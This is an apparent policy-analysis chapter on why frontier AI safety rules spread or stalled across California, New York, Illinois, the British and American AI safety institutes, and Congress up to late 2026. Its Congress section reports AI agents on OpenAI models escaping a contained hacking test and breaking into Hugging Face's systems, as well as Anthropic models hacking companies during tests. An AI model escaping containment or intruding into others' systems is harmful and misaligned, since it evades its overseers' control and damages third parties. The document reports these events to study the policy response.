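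The timing may also have mattered. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that the Trump administration then became significantly more concerned about frontier safety, and state legislators probably noticed. Legislators in several states had already proposed audits by then, so Mythos may explain some of the votes but not where the idea of audits came from.

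### How the three laws compare

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Closely follows the other two |
| Threshold for the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Closely follows the other two |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
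| Reports if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audits | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois deadlines come from the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), published a week after the signing. CSIS gives a 15-day deadline, perhaps from an earlier draft of the bill.

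The laws cover few developers. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26, a range covered by the EU's strictest duties but not by the states' rules. The real number above 10^26 may be higher, because companies don't always publish how much computation they use, and SB 53 also counts the computation used to refine a model after its first training.

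Wilson's typology predicts that laws imposing heavy costs on a few companies need a scandal to pass. California, New York and Illinois passed binding safety laws without one, but SB 53 does not seem to have imposed such costs. It states that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so they had little reason to fight it as they had fought SB 1047. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes so fast. The Illinois law is harder to reconcile with Wilson's prediction because it requires audits.

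### Did the states copy one another?

New York copied from California's law. Both laws include the finding that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Both require a framework that covers the same topics in the same order, and both note that a developer's risk thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Even minor clauses match, such as the rule that a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property.

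The few differences look like edits to a borrowed text. California's legislators wrote that incident reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", while the amended text published by the New York State Senate has only "monitor effectively". Two drafters working independently are unlikely to have written such similar sentences. The Illinois law uses the same structure and definitions, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says legislators modelled it in significant part on the other two.

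But neither New York nor Illinois could have learned from the California law's results. SB 53 had not yet taken effect when Hochul made her deal in December 2025. It had been in effect for six months when Pritzker signed SB 315, but California doesn't have to publish its first summary of reported incidents until January 2027. The two states could only have drawn a political lesson, that a governor close to the industry had signed such a law.

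CSIS reports that leading state legislators coordinated their efforts, and that many of the same civil society organisations, some with the same funders, worked on both the state bills and the EU code of practice. Dunne (2026) concludes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the three laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set". The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* criticises this spread, listing New York's law among misguided mandates that have travelled from state to state.

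Coordinated advocacy probably explains why bills appeared in several states at about the same time, but it doesn't explain why New York's text came to match California's. The bill that Bores and Gounardes got through the legislature differed from SB 53 in its scope, penalties and main prohibition. The two texts converged only when Hochul intervened. If a single group had supplied the same draft to both states, the texts should have been most alike at the start.

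Hochul may have chosen California's wording to avoid a patchwork of different rules for companies operating nationally, a concern mentioned in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Another possible reason is that uniform laws weaken the argument for federal preemption, which relies on that patchwork. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls New York's use of California's wording a "Sacramento Effect", after the Brussels effect. The comparison is loose, because Hochul negotiated the change before any company had to comply with SB 53.

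Developers also had reasons to like a single text. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026 to write the three states' rules into federal law and then preempt the states. The plan shows that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, could accept the bill's successors. It doesn't show that OpenAI arranged the deals in California and New York, because it came after them.

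Federal inaction is the weakest of the four explanations. It left room for state laws, and Anthropic gave it as a reason to support SB 53. But it was the same for all fifty states, so it can't explain why only three passed frontier safety laws or why those laws share wording.

### States that did not follow

Other states had similar texts to copy. The Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, uses California's model and revenue thresholds and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but it was still at an early stage in June 2026, according to CSIS. Democrats control the governorship and both chambers in Massachusetts, as they do in the three states that acted, so party control does not explain why Massachusetts had not passed its bill.

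Michigan's H.B. 4668 was also at an early stage. It differs in requiring audits and in basing its thresholds on spending, with one set at more than $5 million on a single model and the other at more than $100 million on models over a year. Both bills could still pass, so they are better evidence of slow adoption than of refusal. They suggest that a ready-made text is neither necessary for a bill to appear nor sufficient for it to pass. Someone in the state still has to put the bill on the agenda and assemble the votes.

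Most AI bills fail. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 that became law in 2025, or 21% of those under consideration. The count covers all AI bills, including popular ones on deepfakes, so the rate for frontier safety bills could be quite different.

Governors have also blocked or weakened bills broader than SB 1047. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, Associated Press, 2026) reported that legislators were returning with narrower proposals after governors had vetoed or derailed broader ones, including attempts to hold developers responsible for biased systems. The move from SB 1047 to SB 53 therefore fit a general pattern, and may have had less to do with frontier models in particular than the California record suggests.

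Colorado retreated furthest. Its 2024 AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed reluctantly, required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature first postponed the law to the end of June 2026, then replaced it that May, before the original duties had applied (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, *Between Niti and Nyaya*, 2026). Being first was therefore not enough to make Colorado's law a model for other states.

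EU legislators postponed their high-risk rules in the same months. In both places, more companies opposed the wider rules, and those rules had not yet started to apply, which would be important in Pierson's theory of policy feedback.

New York's frontier law could also be changed before it took effect, and Hochul used that time to weaken it. Gounardes has since introduced a State Senate bill to strengthen it, which would require the new office to set minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks by July 2028. Another bill there would add yearly third-party verification. Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 315 had taken effect by early December 2026, so under Pierson's theory both were easier to change than SB 53, which companies had been following for almost a year.

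## National AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each had a public body for testing frontier models before any legislature had passed a frontier safety law. The two governments announced these AI safety institutes in the same week of November 2023, without a vote in Parliament or Congress. Nobody could block them the way California's governor can veto a bill, so they are a useful test of theories so far applied to laws.

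### How Britain set up its institute

In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on frontier AI, with £100 million of initial funding. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its jobs were to research AI safety, find new uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI industry. On 2 November, the last day of an international summit at Bletchley Park, the safety work became the AI Safety Institute. The other two jobs stayed with the science department. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce and then the institute.

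The institute was a unit within a government department, not created by an Act of Parliament, so ministers could set it up, rename it or move it as they chose. It would test advanced models, do research, and share information with other governments and companies. The planned tests covered help with crime and weapons, effects on society such as bias, the strength of a model's safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of a system. The institute was "not a regulator" and would not declare any model safe or decide whether a company could release it.

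The institute's access to models depended on promises. Leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute. The government also promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until 2030, if the institute still needed it. By May 2024 the technical team had more than 30 researchers, according to the *Fourth progress report*. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, gives its funding as £66 million a year and has over 100 technical staff.

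### How the United States set up its own

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, while visiting Britain for the summit. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) places it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute was to support the AI work that President Biden's executive order had assigned to the department two days earlier. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* describes this role and names Elizabeth Kelly as the first director.

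The American body was much smaller from the start. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. It also depended on the companies' consent. Fifteen companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to let the institute test their models before and after release.

### Haas and epistemic communities

Peter Haas, an American political scientist, studied how Mediterranean countries came to cooperate against pollution, and in 1992 set out a general theory of expert influence. He argued that officials who face a problem they don't understand turn to an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise. Its members share values, beliefs about the causes of the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Some members then take government posts, which makes their influence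 last. Haas expected countries whose officials consult the same network to adopt similar policies.

An advocacy coalition can include anyone who shares its beliefs, whereas Haas's experts have influence because officials accept that they know more. If his theory explains the institutes, scientists first agreed on the danger, officials then consulted them, and the scientists or their associates ended up running the new bodies.

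The careers of the people involved fit the theory well. Yoshua Bengio sat on the British taskforce's advisory board, and the government then commissioned him to chair an international report on the science of advanced AI. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, sat on the same board and became the American institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. Hogarth had published an essay in the spring of 2023 urging AI companies to slow down.

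The scientists' letters fit this explanation less well. The call for a six-month pause came out in March 2023, a month before the British taskforce, but the taskforce's original jobs included promoting AI. The statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war followed at the end of May. Neither letter's main demand was a testing institute. The letters may still have influenced which of the taskforce's three jobs ministers cared about most by the autumn.

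The biggest difficulty for Haas's theory is that scientists did not agree. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government called some of the risks "contentious and polarising" and hoped that the institute's research would help to "forge scientific consensus". Bengio's report was to summarise existing research without recommending policies. In Haas's theory expert agreement leads to policy, but the government created the institute partly to produce that agreement. Many of the relevant experts also worked for the companies whose models the institute would test.

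The theory fits events in 2026 better. On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI in 2023. On 30 November Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs, including the warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He then proposed four international principles on human control, transparency, independent checks and beneficial use.

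Prime Minister Burnham quoted his experts' letter as a reason for acting, which is close to what Collier calls smoking-gun evidence, but only for the timing of the announcement. He had already said in September that AI would top the agenda of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also credited talks with the heads of AI companies, and a Commons committee had published similar principles twelve days earlier.

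### The summit as a policy window

The events that Kingdon says usually open a policy window are hard to find in Britain in 2023. Sunak had been prime minister since October 2022, and no AI accident threatened his re-election. His science secretary, Michelle Donelan, called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment", but ChatGPT had been out for almost a year by the time of the AI Safety Summit in November.

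The summit explains the date better. Sunak had said in June that Britain would host it, and a host wants something to announce, so in effect he created his own policy window. This fits poorly with multiple streams theory, in which entrepreneurs wait for windows they can't control, but heads of government ordinarily have the power to create them.

Kingdon's framework explains the choice of policy more easily. The British team already existed, and making it permanent cost little. NIST already had a framework for managing AI risk, which the American institute was to turn into guidelines, tools and benchmarks. The companies had also done part of the preparation. Before Bletchley, the British government encouraged them to publish their safety policies (UK government, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). The institutes therefore met Kingdon's three criteria for a proposal's survival: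 they were feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people who could have obstructed them.

### What the companies gained

The heads of Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI praised the British institute in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, as did senior executives at Meta and Microsoft. Less than a year later, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Meta later rejected the EU's code of practice. Self-interest can easily explain the difference. The institutes imposed no duties on the companies and could not stop a release, while a government test might reassure customers.

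Companies' support for the institutes proves little, because almost every theory predicts that companies would welcome free testing. A stronger claim would be that they promoted the institutes to avoid laws. Britain still had no frontier AI law three years later, which fits this claim. But the British government said in 2023 that its institute's findings would inform regulation, and the United States set up its institute alongside an executive order that required companies to report to the government.

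Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. According to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, officials who reviewed the appointment found no suggestion that he had acted in office in expectation of the job, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specific to Anthropic. These findings concern favours to one company, so a policy that suited the whole industry would have passed the same review.

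Companies have since defended the institutes, which broadly fits Pierson's theory of policy feedback. In July 2026 two British trade associations, techUK and the Startup Coalition, urged Burnham not to break up the science department and cited the institute as one of its achievements, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. He broke up the department anyway but kept the institute. In America, OpenAI asked for more money for the Commerce Department's testers.

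### Copying after Seoul

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, governments published a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", Ilott and Leung recall in *Our First Year*. ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules on AI, counts 28 governments in the agreement. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to build a network of institutes. Sixteen companies also promised there to publish safety frameworks, and California later made that promise enforceable.

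The OECD describes the British institute as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. This is plausible for the later institutes but doubtful for the American one, which Harris announced a day before the British launch. Sunak had revealed his plan in a speech the week before, so the Americans may have borrowed the name, but their institute's tasks came from Biden's order.

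Shipan and Volden's mechanisms of policy diffusion include learning and imitation. Other governments could hardly have learned from the British institute's results, because it published its first technical post on testing models only shortly before the Seoul summit. The speed with which they set up their own institutes and their reuse of the name suggest imitation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that direct help also mattered. Several institutes now use Inspect, the testing software that the British team developed and gave away.

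Haas's theory also predicts this spread, through a shared network of experts, so the spread alone can't show whether his account or imitation explains it better. The exceptions are more informative. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but weren't founding members when the network met in San Francisco that November, while Kenya joined without having signed. The EU sent its AI Office, which enforces a law. Governments copied the label but attached it to quite different bodies, which looks more like imitation than like experts persuading each government to adopt one design.

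### New names and new tasks

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The OECD gives January, but the institute's own date is more reliable. Three days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had attacked excessive concern about AI safety at a summit in Paris. His speech came too late to have caused the change, but Donald Trump's election the previous November could have. The government said that the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

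In June 2025 the American Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed his department's AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept the voluntary testing, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also took on new tasks, including assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign regulation of American companies. In December 2025 the international network of institutes also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

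The American centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The same article reports that the government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

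Control was also moving towards the White House. Former officials told reporters that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to an office there. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to transfer three senior officials, who would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others expect closeness to the president to bring prominence and perhaps money.

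The two bodies stood as follows in early December 2026.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Current name | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Place in government | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House |
| Leadership | Two directors | Acting head only |
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million |
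| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Public findings | Still publishing | Stopped publishing its research |

### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the British government confirmed on 12 October that its scientists were testing the latest models, following work with the developers and the US government.

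The founding documents had treated access as a matter between the institute and the companies. After the episode, another government's consent also mattered, although no law made that government a veto player. The British institute had the larger budget and the more stable staff, but the companies it depended on were mostly American.

### The British bill that never arrived

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. ControlAI also records a promise to give the institute a statutory basis. By December 2026 the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill.

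Britain should have been the easiest place to pass an AI safety law. Labour has had a large majority in the House of Commons since 2024, and the House of Lords can delay a bill but rarely blocks one that the governing party promised to voters. The veto-player model is consistent with this case only because having few veto players makes change possible but not necessarily likely. If the cabinet itself preferred no law, nobody else had to block one, but the model doesn't explain why the cabinet would have that preference.

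Newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. If so, fear of losing favour with a more powerful government did more to delay the bill than anything in British politics. This is close to what Shipan and Volden call coercion, though Washington had no legal authority over Britain.

Policy groups also disagreed about whether Britain's safety institute should become a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supported a narrow bill on frontier safety but opposed giving the safety institute that role, because it could lose its standing as a trusted technical body. Companies may speak more freely to testers who can't fine them. ControlAI wants the safety institute to regulate because voluntary promises can lapse. The 17 days without access strengthen ControlAI's argument but don't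 settle the matter, because a British power to demand models might have caught American companies between two governments.

Pressure for a law grew during 2026. In October Narayan (2026), the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has a Labour majority, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee identified ten gaps in British rules, including no legal power to obtain models, no compulsory incident reports and no authority to stop a release.

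So far the government has looked to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. In October it said it would explore using this bill and the wider regime to deal with AI systems that escape human oversight and to collect reports of near misses. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces only one amendment, which would commit the government to review whether the bill should cover its own services. Using a bill already in progress is a common way to couple the streams, but ministers had not published any duties for frontier developers.

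### Quick to create and easy to redirect

If executive bodies face fewer veto players than laws do, they should appear faster. The dates agree.

| Outcome | First official step | Completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| American institute | Executive order, 30 October 2023 | Announced 1 November 2023 | 2 days |
| British institute | Taskforce, April 2023 | Launched 2 November 2023 | About 6 months |
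| California's frontier law | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 53 signed, September 2025 | Almost 20 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Adopted June 2024 | About 38 months |

The American figure is for an announcement, when the institute still needed a director, staff and money. The comparison is also uneven, since opening an office is easier than imposing duties on companies. A fairer comparison is within the United States, where the executive branch created the institute in days, while bills in Congress to write it into law had not passed three years later.

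The institutes were also easy to redirect. Ministers or appointees changed both bodies' names and tasks without a legislative vote. Burnham's government moved the British institute and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out. Removing a duty from the EU AI Act, by contrast, would have required the approval of the European Parliament and the Council.

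Although both institutes were easy to redirect, neither was abolished when the governing party changed. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute it had inspired continued because NIST could house it under its general powers. Burnham even praised Sunak, a Conservative, for founding the British institute. Flexibility may have helped both survive, since an incoming government that disliked "AI safety" could keep the testers and change what they tested, whereas critics of a fixed statute have more reason to seek its repeal.

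The institutes' budgets did not follow the same pattern as their names. Congress sets the American centre's budget, which in late 2026 was still about the same as in 2024 and roughly an eighth of the British institute's. Britain seems to have broadly kept its promise of steady funding, but the taskforce's original £100 million also paid for other work, so it can't be compared directly with today's £66 million a year. The latest British budget added £500 million to be shared between testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the government has not said how much of it the institute will get.

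A statute would also have made some of the American changes more visible. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it the next month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The centre's reports on particular AI systems had also stopped by then. No law required the government to publish the framework or the reports, so members of Congress could only ask why it had not.

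## The United States Congress: why there was no federal frontier AI law by late 2026

Members of Congress tried repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 to settle who should regulate the most capable AI models. Some proposals would have barred states from regulating them, some would have created federal duties, and several would have done both, but none became law. Almost any theory of the policy process can explain inaction, so the more useful evidence is why each proposal failed and how it differed from the one before.

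### Two failed attempts to bar state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the minority's right to prolong debate, but this budget bill needed only a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could have passed the ban without Democratic votes. But on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

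The vote was a defeat for the large technology companies, and Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025), a press release from a group that campaigns against them, calls it stunning, but the margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, also voted to remove it after his compromise with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, collapsed. Once the ban was going to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote for it.

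They tried again in the autumn with the annual defence bill, but Republican leaders dropped that attempt too. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called it controversial and said that both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (2025).

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025 with Cruz present (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. Punctuated equilibrium theory would predict this move to the executive branch after two defeats in Congress, which it calls venue shopping.

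But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the White House still needed Congress. In March 2026 it published a framework for a national law, arguing that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*).

### From a ban to a bargain

The 2025 ban offered nothing in return for the state laws it would have displaced. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to combine preemption with federal safety duties. Their 269-page draft of 4 June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but let them regulate how people use the models.

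In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). They would also have had to hire private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department's testing centre to check whether their safeguards were adequate. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the law (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026)).

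Much of the June draft was not new. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it borrowed from several earlier bipartisan bills, including one to write the testing centre into law. In April, Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had combined more than 20 proposals in a bill on standards, research and the government's own use of AI, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). The June draft added duties for frontier developers to a similar package.

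The draft had three sponsors from each party, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Safety groups had mixed views, liking the draft's duties but disliking its preemption of state law. LawAI, a legal research group, considered it the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI safety rules, called the preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI paid for advertisements against it in Trahan's home state.

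On 23 July the same six sponsors introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It divides developers into three tiers.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register with the government |
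| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent in three years | Submit to continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause to transparency, audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk, but removed its three-year limit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois.

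The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also borrows from the state laws it was meant to displace. It uses California's computation threshold and definition of a catastrophe, and it repeats a minor clause on share prices that New York had copied from California. The repeated clause is good evidence that the wording spread from Sacramento to Washington, directly or through New York.

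### What happened in July

During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible and that it had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, later told a Senate subcommittee that about 700 of some 10,000 agents had taken part.

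The break-in is the best test so far of Birkland's account of focusing events. It was sudden and unusual, though it damaged computer systems rather than people. Usually nobody can establish the cause of an AI incident, but here the developer admitted responsibility within a week. Organised groups were ready to use the event. Birkland's conditions were therefore mostly met, so his theory predicts a strong effect on the agenda, though not necessarily a law.

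The break-in had a clear effect on the agenda. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, restrict or shut down a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The title of *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) links the bill to the break-in.

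In September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a Senate investigation of OpenAI (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026), and senators of both parties sent the company questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). By mid-September members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

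### Did the break-in change the proposals?

The claim that the break-in put frontier safety on Congress's agenda fails a hoop test, as the similar claim about ChatGPT and the EU did, because the June draft came out six weeks before the break-in. The subject had also come up in Congress before then. At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the government license powerful models, and in September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed compulsory federal evaluation before release.

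A weaker claim is that the break-in made the proposals stricter. Compared with the June draft, the FRONTIER Act cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. It also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days, if the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, identifies this suspension power as the really new part of the bill.

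The dates make it unlikely that the break-in produced either change. Trahan's office dated its bill summary file 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, and the summary already describes the suspension power in detail, including hearings, appeals and criminal penalties. Perhaps staff added all of this in the five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, but nobody had yet traced the intrusion to a frontier developer.

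Other explanations fit better than the hacking incident. The 72-hour deadline was already in New York's law and in the one Illinois had adopted on 6 July. The suspension power may be a response to the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. LawAI argued at the time that the episode showed the need for a transparent legal procedure. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause makes more sense as a limit on the executive than as a response to a hacking incident.

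The bill's text does not mention the break-in. In the statements collected in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), only one of the bill's six sponsors, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, referred to it directly. Her sentence began "Just this week", which suggests that the bill was already finished when she cited the break-in as another reason to support it.

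The Kill Switch Act is the better candidate for a bill caused by the event. But it contains a graduated scale of emergency measures, rules on preserving evidence and two levels of penalties, which is a lot to write in two days. Lieu also cited the two Anthropic models. It seems likelier that he and Moran had already written most of the bill and chose that week to introduce it. Kingdon thought solutions were usually matched to problems in this way. A draft dated before 16 July would confirm this explanation.

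Later proposals are harder to interpret because the Hugging Face break-in in July was only the first in a series of events, and by November no one could separate its effect from the rest. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during tests. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. More disclosures followed in October, including reports of intrusions into government websites.

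### The Senate in September

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents. Altman declined to appear. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the OpenAI hack was the hearing's main example. Hawley wanted companies to be liable for damage their systems cause, on the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development.

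The main objection was that China would not slow down. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, both raised it. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The break-in had given senators a shared example, but it had not settled whether American rules would do more good than harm. More detail about the break-in could not answer that question, which makes it a case of ambiguity rather than uncertainty in Herweg and colleagues' terms.

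Meanwhile, Senators Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a stricter bill than the one in the House. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks. The draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their models to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

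A duty of care resembles the main requirement in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years before. Thune and Cruz were unlikely sponsors of such a duty a year earlier, and the incidents may well have changed their minds. But the account relies on unnamed aides and a lobbyist, the negotiators had published no text, and they still disagreed about who would run the tests. Cruz had also cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

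Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump had called the safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. On 29 September he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord that promised internal controls and outside auditors. Legislators who opposed a law could then point to the accord, although no one could enforce it.

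### After the midterm elections

On 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. The new Congress was due to meet in January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Hendrix, 2026, *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*).

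That question combined two subjects, and data centres seem to have influenced voters more. They use land, water and electricity in particular towns, so voters can see them. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) lists winning candidates who had promised to halt data centre construction. Some winners had also campaigned on AI models themselves. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan, wanted a federal agency to regulate frontier models, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 AI Act, won a House seat there. The poll is good evidence that AI had become an electoral issue, but it doesn't measure how many voters wanted safety duties for developers.

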